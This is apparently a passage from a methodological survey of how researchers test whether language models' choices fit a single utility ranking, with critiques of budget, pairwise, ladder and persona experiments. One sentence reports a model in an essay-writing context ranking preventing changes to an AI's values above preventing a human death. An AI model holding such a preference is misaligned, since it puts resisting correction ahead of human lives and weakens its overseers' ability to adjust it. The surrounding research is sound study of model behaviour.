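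(x′/x)ᵃ (y′/y)¹⁻ᵃ ≤ a(x′/x) + (1 − a)(y′/y) = (px′ + qy′)/m ≤ 1.

The equality holds because a/x = p/m and (1 − a)/y = q/m, and the last step holds because (x′, y′) costs at most m. The left-hand side is U(x′, y′) divided by U(x, y), so no affordable bundle has higher utility than the one the agent bought. Since U doesn't depend on the prices, it rationalizes every round, so GARP holds and the CCEI is 1. The same argument works for more than two goods. If a is 0 or 1, the agent buys only one good, and the amount of that good serves as its utility.

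The check on prices doesn't detect this fixed-share rule either. The ratio x/y equals aq/((1 − a)p), which falls whenever the relative price of the first good, p/q, rises, so the rank correlation between the two ratios is exactly −1. The agent buys fewer units of a good when its price rises only because the 50 points it spends on that good buy fewer units.

The utility function that Chen and colleagues fitted to the choices indicates that GPT-3.5 was not splitting its points evenly. The function has two parameters. One is the weight on the first good (in the risk version, on the larger payment), and the other, ρ, describes how readily the agent switches to the cheaper good. An agent that spends a constant share of its budget on each good, as in an even split, has ρ = 0. The estimates of ρ for GPT-3.5 were all close to one half.

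| | Risk | Time | Social | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, GPT-3.5 | 0.508 | 0.504 | 0.512 | 0.501 |
| Weight, people | 0.618 | 0.513 | 0.735 | 0.583 |
| ρ, GPT-3.5 | 0.488 | 0.466 | 0.520 | 0.491 |
| ρ, people | 0.335 | 0.981 | 0.330 | 0.386 |

If both parameters are exactly one half, the function ranks bundles by √x + √y. An agent that maximizes it spends the share q/(p + q) of its budget on the first good. In the original wording of the prompt, 1 point buys r units of the first good or s units of the second, so p = 1/r and q = 1/s, and the share becomes r/(r + s). The agent therefore divides its points in proportion to the two numbers in the prompt. If a point buys 3 units of the first good or 1 unit of the second, it puts 75 points on the first and 25 on the second.

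So one line of arithmetic would produce nearly the same estimates as GPT-3.5's choices. It would also explain why GPT-3.5's estimates hardly changed between versions, while people's changed a great deal, since someone who keeps most of the money for herself need not favor meat as strongly. The match doesn't prove that the model was doing arithmetic on the printed numbers, because an agent that really ranked everything by √x + √y would make the same choices.

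The rewording gives some further evidence that GPT-3.5 tended to divide its points in proportion to the printed numbers. An agent that still did so would now put more points on the more expensive good and buy equal quantities of both. The correlation with price would disappear, and in the risk and time versions it nearly did (−0.05 and −0.12). Always buying equal quantities would satisfy GARP, because it maximizes the smaller of x and y, but GPT-3.5's CCEI was only about 0.9. It may have leaned toward this rule without following it exactly.

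Chen and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "50-50 split" are common in writing about how to divide things, and that the model falls back on them when the wording is unfamiliar. With listed options, it may go "all or nothing" and take the first or last one. Either habit would pass the test if the model kept to it. Always taking the first of 11 options along the budget line, for example, means always buying a single good, which is a case of constant shares. Switching can produce violations: if the model spends everything on the first good at prices (2, 1) and everything on the second at prices (1, 2), each purchase would have cost half as much in the other round, and the CCEI is 0.5. The low scores therefore suggest that GPT-3.5 switched between rules, which is worse for consistency than following a crude one.

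A tester can check whether a model's choices depend on the goods by keeping the numbers the same and changing the goods. If the model divides its points between fresh meat and spoiled meat as it did between meat and tomatoes, its utility function describes how it responds to the numbers rather than its preferences between the goods.

### The same test on later models

In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) repeated the risk and social versions with four later models. They again used 25 rounds, two goods and 100 runs, and kept each developer's default temperature. In their baseline, each prompt included the model's answers from earlier rounds. They also tried putting all 25 tasks into one prompt, and replacing the open question with 21 listed options. The table gives average CCEIs.

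| Model and version | Baseline | All tasks in one prompt | 21 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, risk | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o, social | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3, risk | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| DeepSeek-V3, social | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, risk | 0.953 | 0.841 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, social | 0.968 | 0.756 | 0.936 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, risk | 0.980 | 0.739 | 0.902 |
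| Qwen2.5 7B, social | 0.994 | 0.889 | 0.916 |

The two small models still had trouble with listed options, which had lowered GPT-3.5's CCEI by 0.09 to 0.22, but the two large models did not. Wang and colleagues also simulated 100 random choosers, whose CCEIs were significantly lower than those of all four models.

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 both score so close to 1 that the test can't distinguish them, and the scores don't show how the models reached them. Because each prompt repeated the earlier answers, a model could stay consistent by copying its previous division. The repetition also breaks one of the conditions under which a CCEI of 1 guarantees GARP, that each choice depends only on that round's budget. Wang and colleagues treat a CCEI of 1 as a pass, so a pass rate for GARP itself would also have been worth reporting.

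There is some reason to suspect that models follow simple rules here too. In a separate game without prices, GPT-4o had $100 to divide with a stranger and chose $50 in all 100 runs. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do LLMs Want?* that most of the open-weight models they tested (models whose weights anyone can download) also offered close to an even split in such games. Presenting the decision as a currency exchange moved the models toward keeping more. An even split without prices doesn't show whether a model would divide the points or the payoffs equally once prices differed. It could follow either rule throughout a budget test and score 1.

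### Expert personas

According to Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, giving a model an expert role makes its spending much less consistent. Wen gave o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons step by step before answering, one of three roles in its standing instructions: a basic agent, a biotechnology expert or an economist. Each role had 100 runs of 25 rounds, with 100 points and two goods.

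| Agent | GARP violations | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 99 | 0.916 |
| Basic agent, second set of runs | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |
| GPT-3.5, attributed to Chen and colleagues | 3 | 0.873 |

These figures are hard to accept. If the violation counts are failed runs out of 100, GPT-3.5 had 97 runs with a CCEI of 1, so its average must be at least 0.97, not 0.873. Chen and colleagues' own averages for that model are 0.997 and above. The biotechnology expert would have had 12 perfect runs, which account for 0.12 of its 0.127 average, so the other 88 would average less than 0.01. In nearly every run, the agent could then have saved 99% of its spending in its worst round. If the counts are instead violations per run, the averages are possible, but the GPT-3.5 row still doesn't match its source. Wen also describes a correlation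 in the same table as agreement with human subjects, but the human subjects themselves score −0.75 on it, so it makes sense only as the relation between price and quantity that Chen and colleagues measured.

Better evidence suggests otherwise. Wang and colleagues gave their four models 14 personas, including occupations with lists of typical tasks. None of the 112 comparisons with the baseline showed a significant change in CCEI, although the same personas often changed what the models chose in games. This is what we would expect if a persona changes tastes but not their consistency. For example, a biotechnology expert who spends 90% of every budget on safety equipment has constant budget shares, and so passes. A role should lower the score only if it makes the model apply different standards in different rounds, which might happen if the role has several unranked priorities. That may explain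 Wen's result, but we can't tell from the table. Andrews recommends fixing one role for each batch of questions and testing within that batch, since a forecaster and a shopper need not agree.

### Moral questions with prices

Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, applied the test to opinions. The survey had five statements, such as that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, or to accept some risk to a few people to save many. A model rated each from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and each set of five answers counts as a bundle.

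In the first of 161 rounds, a model could give any answers it liked. The other 160 rounds put prices on the answers. In a round where the first statement had price 2 and the others price 1, every option satisfied 2q₁ + q₂ + q₃ + q₄ + q₅ = 12, where q₁ to q₅ are the five answers, so one more step of agreement with the first statement meant two fewer steps in total on the others. Other rounds counted some answers from the opposite end of the scale, so that the model "spent" by disagreeing with those statements. This avoided the assumption that more is always better, which makes no sense for opinions. Since models often got the arithmetic wrong, each round with prices listed 100 random sets of answers that met the constraint, and the model chose one by number.

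An exact GARP test is unfair here because the lists may omit a model's favorite option. A model that maximizes a fixed function would then take the next best. If it picks the missing option in a later round, GARP treats it as having passed that option over earlier, so even a perfect maximizer can fail. Seror therefore tested only whether a model is more consistent than a random chooser facing the same lists. For each model, Seror generated 1,000 sets of random picks from the lists that model had seen and calculated a CCEI for each set. A model passes at the 5% level if no more than 5% of the random sets score at least as high as it did.

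Seror tested 39 models in October 2024. Seven passed at the 5% level.

| Model | CCEI | Share of random sets scoring as high |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental version) | 0.417 | 0.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.400 | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024 preview) | 0.400 | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.389 | 3.5% |
| Qwen1.5 110B Chat | 0.385 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.333 | 4.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.385 | 4.9% |

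These results are too weak to support Seror's conclusion that at least one model from each provider behaves as if it had approximately stable moral preferences. With 39 models, about two would pass at the 5% level by chance. Seven passed, but a standard correction for testing so many models would require a share of about 0.1% for any one of them, and the lowest is 0.6%. Five of the 37 models with published scores, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, were less consistent than at least 95% of their random sets, and chance would again account for about two. Models can evidently be less consistent than random choice. Size and quality didn't help much, since a model with 1 billion parameters passed and Llama 3.1 with 405 billion scored below 88% of its random sets.

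A CCEI of 0.4 is also very low, because a choice then reveals a preference only over options that were at least 60% cheaper. Seror warns against reading the scores as measures of coherence, because the lists lower them by an unknown amount. Running a simulated maximizer through the same lists would show by how much.

Simple rules matter less here than on ordinary budgets. Several models answered "Option 1" in every constrained round, but the lists were in random order, so the test treats this as random choice. A model that always took the set of answers nearest the middle of the scale would do much better on the test, because it would be maximizing a fixed function of the answers. Seror estimated ideal answers for the seven models that passed, and they all lie between 2.2 and 3.1 on the scale from 0 to 5, with similar weights on the five statements. The models may all be morally neutral,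 but a random chooser would produce much the same estimates, because the design uses opposite corners of the scale about equally often and treats the five statements alike. Mistral Medium added a note to an answer calling it "just a random selection".

### Points left over

None of these experiments clearly gave the model a reason or an opportunity to spend less than its whole budget. Seror's options all cost exactly 12. Chen and colleagues asked for bundles on the budget line, and Wang and colleagues discarded answers whose points didn't add up to 100. Wen asked for choices "within the given budget", which leaves it unclear whether the model could spend less.

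A model that divides exactly 100 points because the prompt tells it to is following an instruction, so these tests can't separate a maximizer from a satisficer with a target. Suppose instead that a model spends 80 of its 100 points on a bundle and can't use the other 20. The usual GARP test would miss the waste because it treats the 80 points spent as the budget. If the tester uses all 100 points as the budget, this one purchase violates GARP because the bundle cost less than the budget. The violation disappears only if the tester scales the budget down to 80 points or less, so the CCEI can't exceed 0.8.

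Researchers could easily change Chen and colleagues' prompt to tell the model that it may leave points unspent and that unspent points are worth nothing. If the model always spent everything under those instructions, that would be some evidence that it wants more, or at least that it knows it is supposed to want more.

### Few tests of newer models

Few published GARP tests cover models released in 2025 or 2026. The newest model in the GARP tests above is the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. In August 2026, Andrews listed only three GARP tests of language models, one by Chen and colleagues, one by Wen and one by Seror. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such tests find models rational in some narrow domains and fragile in others, and the results depend on the prompt, the model and its version. The survey adds that no current study runs GARP or SARP on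 models trained with a newer group of alignment methods. Results for GPT-3.5 shouldn't stand in for tests of those models. Listed options greatly lowered GPT-3.5's CCEI but made no difference to GPT-4o's, so at least one of GPT-3.5's weaknesses had disappeared within two years.

Andrews points out that Chen and colleagues used two goods and few budgets, and expects GARP to be a harder test in richer settings, where answers from models cost far less than answers from people. More budgets would help, because each one adds chances for a conflict, but Crawford and Tian's calculations showed that more goods can make the test easier to pass. A tester who wants a harder test for a model that already scores 1.000 would do better to keep two goods and ask for 500 rounds, each in a fresh conversation so that the model can't copy its earlier answers.

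## Language models choosing between pairs and lists of options

A tester who doesn't use budgets can offer a language model any option that can be described in a sentence, such as a coffee mug or a nuclear war. Testers usually give the model two options and ask which it prefers. Pairs alone let them check whether the model's choices form a cycle, but not whether its choices from pairs agree with its choices from longer lists. They therefore test only one of the two requirements that Schenone separated.

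### Five hundred outcomes and one utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed 23 language models two descriptions at a time, asked which implied state of the world they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They asked each model about each pair ten times in each order and used the 20 answers to estimate the probability that it would choose one description over the other.

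They then fitted a random utility model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It draws the utility of each outcome x from a normal distribution with mean μₓ and variance σₓ², so that

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This probability is above one half exactly when μₓ is above μᵧ, so the means give a single ranking of all the outcomes. The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs. Mazeika and colleagues asked about 8,965 of them, concentrating on pairs whose fitted means were close, and used the means to predict which option the model would favor in other pairs, drawn at random.

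The predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o, compared with 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Accuracy was higher for models that scored better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects (correlation 0.76). Mazeika and colleagues conclude from this that coherent preferences emerge as language models grow in scale.

The fit does test for a single ranking, because it predicts choices that weren't used in the fitting. But a high score doesn't require a complete ranking. Suppose a model sorts the 500 outcomes into six equal piles, from worst to best, and always prefers the outcome from the better pile. When both outcomes are in the same pile, it chooses arbitrarily but makes the same choice every time it gets that pair. Two random outcomes are in the same pile about 16.5% of the time. The fitted utilities are right only about half the time on those pairs,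 so they predict about 92% of all choices correctly, which is GPT-4o's score.

This model would rarely produce a cycle either. Three outcomes can form a cycle only if all three are in one pile, which happens 2.7% of the time, and arbitrary answers then form a cycle a quarter of the time, so the overall rate is 0.7%. Mazeika and colleagues report a rate below 1% for the largest models, although the logarithm they give for GPT-4o, −1.61, corresponds to about 2.5% in base 10 or 20% in base *e*. We don't know that GPT-4o sorts outcomes into piles, but its accuracy and its few cycles don't rule it out. Reporting the accuracy separately for pairs with similar utilities would help to show whether it does.

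Mazeika and colleagues also tested expected utility. They asked models about gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared the fitted utility of each gamble with the average utility of its prizes. The difference was smaller for models with higher exam scores, with a correlation of −0.87. This comparison depends on the sizes of the utilities as well as their order, and the sizes come from assuming that the noise is normal. Stretching the scale unevenly would change the difference but not the ranking of the outcomes. The result is evidence for expected utility only if the assumption about the noise is right.

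Some of their evidence goes beyond choices between pairs. They trained linear probes, simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to predict the utilities. The probes did little better than chance on the smallest Llama model tested and almost as well as the fitted utilities on the largest. The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. These results make it more plausible that something inside the larger models corresponds to the ranking, but neither shows how complete the ranking is.

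### Improving one option step by step

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether a ranking of this kind extends to new options. If a model prefers A to B, and A+ is A with more of what makes A good, the model should prefer A+ to B. A model that prefers A+ to A, A to B and B to A+ has cyclic preferences.

The researchers took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a "ladder" for each, with seven versions ordered from worst to best and the original in the middle. One ladder in MINT Lab's *Incoherent Values?*, a slide presentation of the study, starts from a person being happy for ten minutes. The lowest step is a faint flicker of contentment, and the highest is happiness more intense than the person has ever felt. People corrected some of the ladders, and the researchers kept the 100 whose steps GPT-5.5 could put in the intended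 order and that passed two other checks.

They tested ten models, six with reasoning both off and on, which made 16 configurations. When shown two steps of the same ladder, a model preferred the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. That rate is partly due to selection, since they had dropped the ladders that GPT-5.5 could not order.

The harder test compared every step of each ladder with each of 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times per pair, again with ten trials in each order. For each ladder and alternative, this gives a curve of seven win rates, one per step, which should never fall as the ladder option improves. Each configuration produced 3,000 such curves, and on average only 59.5% of them never fell. For example, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between steps on the happiness ladder and saving one alligator from death. The ladder option's win rate fell between steps 3 and 4, and again between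 steps 6 and 7, although the human was happier at the later step both times.

If falls were equally likely at each of the six transitions and independent of one another, a 59.5% pass rate would mean that about one transition in twelve was a fall. An agent that picked its answer to each prompt by coin toss and then gave the same answer every time would pass on only 3% of curves, so most of the models were far from random.

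### How much of this is sampling error

Sampling error could in principle explain much of the shortfall. Ajayi and colleagues illustrate a passing curve with the win rates 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90. If these were a model's true probabilities and its 20 answers at each step were independent draws, its observed win rates would rise or stay level at every step only about 40% of the time. By that standard, 59.5% would not be evidence of incoherence, and a coherent model would not reach the "near-100%" that the researchers expect.

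However, Ajayi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, where a model gives nearly the same answer each time to the same prompt. The 20 trials are then little more than two prompts, one for each order, repeated ten times. The reported win rates were also mostly near 0 or 1. A fall in the win rate therefore usually means that the model changed its answer in at least one order when the ladder option got better, so sampling error probably explains only a small part of the result. Sampling error may matter more with reasoning on, because a small difference early in a long chain of reasoning can change the final answer. Running the experiment twice and counting how many of the falls recur would measure it.

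Uninformative curves can also pass the test. If the fixed alternative is far better than every step of the ladder, a sensible model never picks the ladder option, and that option's win rate stays at zero, which counts as never falling. A flat 50% win rate also passes, so a model that always answers "A" passes on all 3,000 curves. That model would score only 50% on ordering the steps of a ladder, so a reader needs both numbers to catch it.

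A genuine fall in the probability of choosing the ladder option is a serious failure, though subtler than a cycle of majority answers. Suppose a model always prefers step 4 to step 3, but chooses the ladder option over the alternative 90% of the time at step 3 and 80% at step 4. Its majority answers contain no cycle, so it satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. But no mixture of rankings can produce these choices. Every ranking in the mixture must place step 4 above step 3, so any ranking that places step 3 above the alternative also places step 4 above it, and the model would have to choose step 4 over the alternative at least 90% of the time. Ajayi and colleagues' test is therefore close to a test of random utility in the broad sense, with no assumption about the form of the noise.

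### Reasoning, size and post-training

Ajayi and colleagues tested six models both with and without reasoning before the answer. In five of them, letting the model reason first made its curves less likely to fall.

| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Curves that never fall, reasoning on | Curves with a significant rise, reasoning off | Curves with a significant rise, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
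| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

The last two columns show how often a statistical test found that the win rate rose along the ladder. This share was lower with reasoning for all six models, probably because reasoning makes models more decisive, so more of their curves stay flat near 0 or 1. Opus 4.6, which has the highest score in the table, also has notably flat curves, according to Ajayi and colleagues. Flat curves can be coherent, since someone may reasonably hold that no amount of brief happiness outweighs a life. But they also make a high score easier to get, so part of the apparent gain from reasoning may reflect a loss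 of statistical power.

Larger models did not consistently do better, contrary to what Mazeika and colleagues' claim would suggest. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, at 60.0%, scored slightly higher than GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's answers, may make the small model more coherent. The two studies don't directly contradict each other. If larger models sort outcomes into broad groups more reliably, a fitted utility function will be more accurate, but the models may still choose arbitrarily between a ladder option and an alternative of similar value.

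The base version of GLM-4.5 had the lowest score, 10.1%. GLM-4.5 Hybrid, which its developer trained further, scored 79.5% without reasoning. The researchers measured the two differently, so the gap may not reflect a large effect of post-training. They read the base model's probabilities directly, so even a drop from 0.412 to 0.411 counted as a fall, whereas the other models' win rates came from 20 answers and often tied. The base model's curves followed a rising line more closely than most. A fair comparison would use the probabilities of both versions.

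MINT Lab takes the base model's score as strong support for the view that a base model is a superposition of many possible personas, from which post-training selects. This doesn't follow, because a mixture of coherent personas would not produce falls in the probability of choosing the ladder option. If each persona ranks the steps of the ladder correctly, and the chance of drawing each persona doesn't depend on the question, that probability cannot fall from one step to the next. The falls would have to come from personas that misjudge the ladder, or from questions that change which persona answers.

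There is better evidence that training can give a model a particular ranking. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly with language models and trained Llama 3.1 8B to copy the assembly's choices. The model's agreement with the assembly on test questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%.

Ajayi and colleagues also think that models are less consistent on topics where their training text disagrees. Among models without reasoning, 68% of curves for ladders about life and species never fell, compared with 40% for religion and 38% for personal freedom. These percentages come from only four ladders about life and species, three about personal freedom and one about religion. Ladders about saving lives may also have fewer falling curves simply because models prefer saving lives to most alternatives at every step.

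### Order and an irrelevant third option

Buchanan and Foster's experiment also tested whether option scores stay fixed across prompts. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios, each described in the prompt by an expected return from 2% to 18% and a standard deviation from 10% to 55%. Buchanan and Foster measured several kinds of consistency on a scale from 0 to 1.

All twelve models scored 1.000 on dominance, which means favoring a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk. The transitivity index uses only triples in which the first two choices form a chain, such as a over b and b over c, and measures how often the model then prefers a to c. A model choosing at random would score 0.5. Eleven models scored 0.957 or more, and Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857.

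The models did much worse when the researchers offered the same portfolio under both labels. The index is 1 if the model picks labels A and B equally often, and 0 if it always picks the same one. The researchers also added a third portfolio that was worse than both others on return and risk, and measured how much the odds between the original two changed. For a single comparison, an index of 0.5 means the odds changed by a factor of three.

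| Model | Transitivity | Same portfolio under both labels | Adding a worse third portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.836 | 0.920 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.797 | 0.327 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.122 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.009 | 0.301 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.503 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.072 | 0.498 |

Buchanan and Foster's estimates suggest that a preference for one label does have economic consequences, although they say it has none because it appears only when the two portfolios are identical. Qwen 3 14B favored the first option and scored 0.001 for identical portfolios, which corresponds to an advantage of about 7.6 logits. They estimate that one more percentage point of expected return adds 0.63 logits to a portfolio's score. If the advantage of coming first is constant, as their method assumes, it equals the effect of about 12 percentage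 points of expected return, which is most of the range from 2% to 18%.

The effect doesn't show up in the other scores because the researchers average over both orders before testing dominance and transitivity. An investor who asks only once doesn't get that averaging, so the order can still influence the answer.

They also say that the models most biased by position are the most affected by the third portfolio, but the correlation between the two indices across all twelve models is only about 0.24. Gemma 2 9B handled identical portfolios fairly well and the third portfolio badly, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did the reverse. The two problems may have different causes.

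The third portfolio is like camera C, the inferior camera that moved buyers toward camera B. If adding a third option lowers a model's odds of choosing a over b from 30:1 to 10:1, the model violates Luce's condition but still nearly always chooses a. Buchanan and Foster think the order of the models' preferences is fairly stable, and that changes in the strength of those preferences become visible only when two portfolios are almost equally attractive.

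Outright reversals are common in other tests. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay (2026) asked four open-source models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to recommend films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. The table gives the lowest and highest violation rates among the four.

| Condition | Violation rates |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | 5–13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 30–59% |
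| Sen's alpha | 37–65% |
| Sen's beta | 4–6% |

These rates need different benchmarks. Random answers to three pairs form a cycle 25% of the time, so all four models were well below chance on transitivity. In a test of alpha, a model might pick a film from a long list and then be offered that film with one other. A random choice switches to the other film half the time, or to one of the others two thirds of the time if there are two. The highest alpha rate is therefore no better than chance on lists of those lengths, and the lowest is not much better. The low rate for beta may mean little, since beta rules nothing out when a model picks a single film.

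Upadhyay concludes that the models' choices from pairs are much more consistent than their choices from sets. The portfolio results agree with this, as do GPT-3.5's lower scores when it picked from 11 listed bundles. In Schenone's terms, the models mostly satisfy τ, the condition on pairs, but often violate ρ, which ties longer menus to pairs. This weakens the case for coherence that rests on pairs alone. A model could reach 92% in Mazeika and colleagues' test and still choose differently when the question listed three outcomes.

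### Allowing a model not to choose

All these tests force the model to pick an option, so its answer may not express a preference. The model may have no view about whether ten minutes of a person's happiness are better than an alligator's life. This differs from indifference in the economist's sense, which a small improvement to either option would break. For example, someone exactly indifferent between two drinks will choose one if a dollar is added to it. Someone who can't compare the happiness with the alligator's life may still be unable to compare them when the person becomes slightly happier. A model forced to answer may then choose the happiness at one level of happiness and the alligator at the next.

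This would explain some of the falls that Ajayi and colleagues found without any cycle of strict preferences. It would also change how we interpret the decisiveness that Mazeika and colleagues treat as a sign of complete preferences. GPT-4o gave its favored answer 90.3% of the time on average, but a model that has to say "A" or "B" can consistently pick the same one even when it has no preference between the options.

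A tester can check this by adding "no preference" as a third answer and seeing whether models choose it in the cases that produced the conflicts. If they do, the conflicts reflect missing preferences. If they strictly prefer one option each time, the conflicts are real. But the portfolio results suggest that adding an answer can change the odds between the other options, so the tester should ask each question with and without "no preference".

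An agent that may abstain on any question can avoid every violation by abstaining on all of them, so a report on such a test has to give the abstention rate alongside the violation rate. The fairest baseline is a random chooser that abstains equally often, since every abstention removes comparisons that could have conflicted.

### Whether the same agent answers every prompt

A test for a single utility function assumes that the same agent makes all the choices. This is usually a safe assumption for a person, but a language model can write in the role of almost anyone, and the prompt influences which role it takes. Suppose a model has two roles with exactly opposite rankings, and each question puts it in one of them at random with equal probability. Each role is consistent, but the pooled answers to three pairs form a cycle a quarter of the time, as often as they would if a coin toss decided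 each answer.

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the surrounding task changes a model's choices. Five models answered the same questions in response to a neutral prompt and while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Each model could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering.

One experiment asked language models to compare pairs drawn from 15 countries on six questions, such as which had better "vibes" or which was more democratic. For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of contexts, 300 comparisons in all, and found statistically significant differences in 37% of them. With Llama 3.3 70B, they also tried rewording the prompt and changing the temperature. Changing the task produced significant differences in 37% of that model's comparisons, rewording in 10%, and changing the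 temperature in about 5%, the rate expected by chance.

The other experiment repeated Mazeika and colleagues' method with 50 outcomes, with a question about every pair and a separate utility function fitted in each context. The overall rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Rankings within a single subject, such as human lives or animals, varied much more, and 60.8% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair of contexts. This fits the idea that models reliably sort outcomes into broad groups but order the outcomes within each group less reliably.

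Trhlik and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.6, when writing a school essay, ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region for six of seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three contexts.

They also report that "exchange rates" between outcomes varied across five contexts by a factor of 2.47 for the median pair. For each pair, they divided one fitted utility by the other in each context, then divided the largest ratio by the smallest. Using the extremes of five contexts overstates the typical difference between two contexts, which was a factor of 1.55. Sampling error also increases the measured variation, especially when a utility is close to zero.

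Trhlik and colleagues found that the ratio between the utility of a life and that of a large sum of money varied by a factor of 1.89 across contexts. The monetary equivalent of a life could change by much more than the near doubling they report, because the ratio compares utilities rather than amounts. Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities that rise with the logarithm of the quantity. If the utility of N dollars is ln N, doubling the utility of a life squares the equivalent sum, turning $1,000 into $1 million.

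It isn't clear whose preferences these differences reveal. A model writing a Reddit post may pick the option that suits the post, or the one it expects the user to want. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers about the user. Either way, choices from different contexts belong in one record only if the tester wants to know whether a single ranking holds across all of them.

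This is why Andrews advises testing one role at a time. The tester would put the same instructions before every menu and look for conflicts only among those answers. A separate comparison would show how far the rankings of different roles agree. The neutral prompt also needs its own test. Trhlik and colleagues found that it produced its own style of reasoning and was the second most unusual of the five contexts, so a result from it doesn't automatically carry over to the others.

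The advice has a limit, because an analyst can invent roles to explain away any conflict. If the model chose a over b in one question and b over a in another, the analyst can claim that a different role answered each. Like a utility function that changes with the menu, this explanation fits every possible record of choices. As with descriptions of options, the tester has to name the roles before seeing the choices, and each role has to face enough overlapping menus that its choices could conflict.

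Writing a news article and writing a Reddit post meet this standard. The prompt states the task, many different questions can share it, and there are reasons apart from the choices to expect a writer to answer differently. Reordering two portfolios or rewording a question without changing its meaning doesn't meet the standard, because neither makes someone a different investor. If a model's ranking changes with order or wording, the tester should count the conflict.

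Personas can't easily explain away the falls that Ajayi and colleagues found either. In the runs without reasoning, every question used the same prompt, which assigned no role, and only the two options differed. To attribute a fall between steps 3 and 4 to a change of persona, an analyst would have to say that making a person slightly happier brought out a different persona. That may be what happens inside the model, but then the utility function would depend on the options. Personas would help explain the choices only if the analyst could predict from the wording of new options which persona would answer, and the choices then matched that persona's ranking.

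## What a violation shows, and what a pass shows

A failed WARP or GARP test shows that no single ranking of the options, as the tester described them, fits the agent's recorded choices, but it doesn't show why. At least seven causes can produce a violation, and they leave different patterns in the choices.

| Cause | Pattern | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | Conflicts involve options of similar value and change from run to run | Repeat every question and see which conflicts come back |
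| Arithmetic slips | Conflicts cluster on budgets with awkward prices | Print what each division of the money would buy |
| Wording or order | The answer changes with phrasing or position | Ask in every wording and order, and score each version separately |
| Change of persona | Answers agree within a role and conflict between roles | Fix one role and test again |
| Threshold with a varying search order | Choices vary among the good options, even if one is far better | Make one good option much better |
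| Incomplete preferences | The agent wavers between two options, even after a small improvement to one | Improve one option slightly |
| Several objectives | The same conflict comes back on every run | Offer options that differ on only one objective |

### Telling the causes apart

The simplest follow-up is to repeat the questions. Most conflicts that come from sampling error will vanish on a second run, with new ones appearing elsewhere, while a conflict between objectives will return every time. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, repeats an example from Kenneth May in which someone judges options by three criteria and prefers whichever is better on at least two. Suppose she ranks three jobs a, b, c by pay, b, c, a by prestige, and c, a, b by location. Then a beats b on pay and location, b beats c on pay and prestige, and c beats a on prestige and location. Her rule isn't random,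 so asking her again won't remove the cycle, but the cycle does disappear if the jobs differ only in pay.

Wording effects and arithmetic slips are harder to separate. GPT-3.5's scores fell when Chen and colleagues restated the prices, and either cause could explain the drop. A tester could print the quantities that each division of the points would buy, so that the model has nothing to calculate. If the scores then recovered, arithmetic would be the more likely cause. Andrews recommends writing each problem as numbers first and then describing it in several ways, so that conflicting choices across the descriptions count as a violation.

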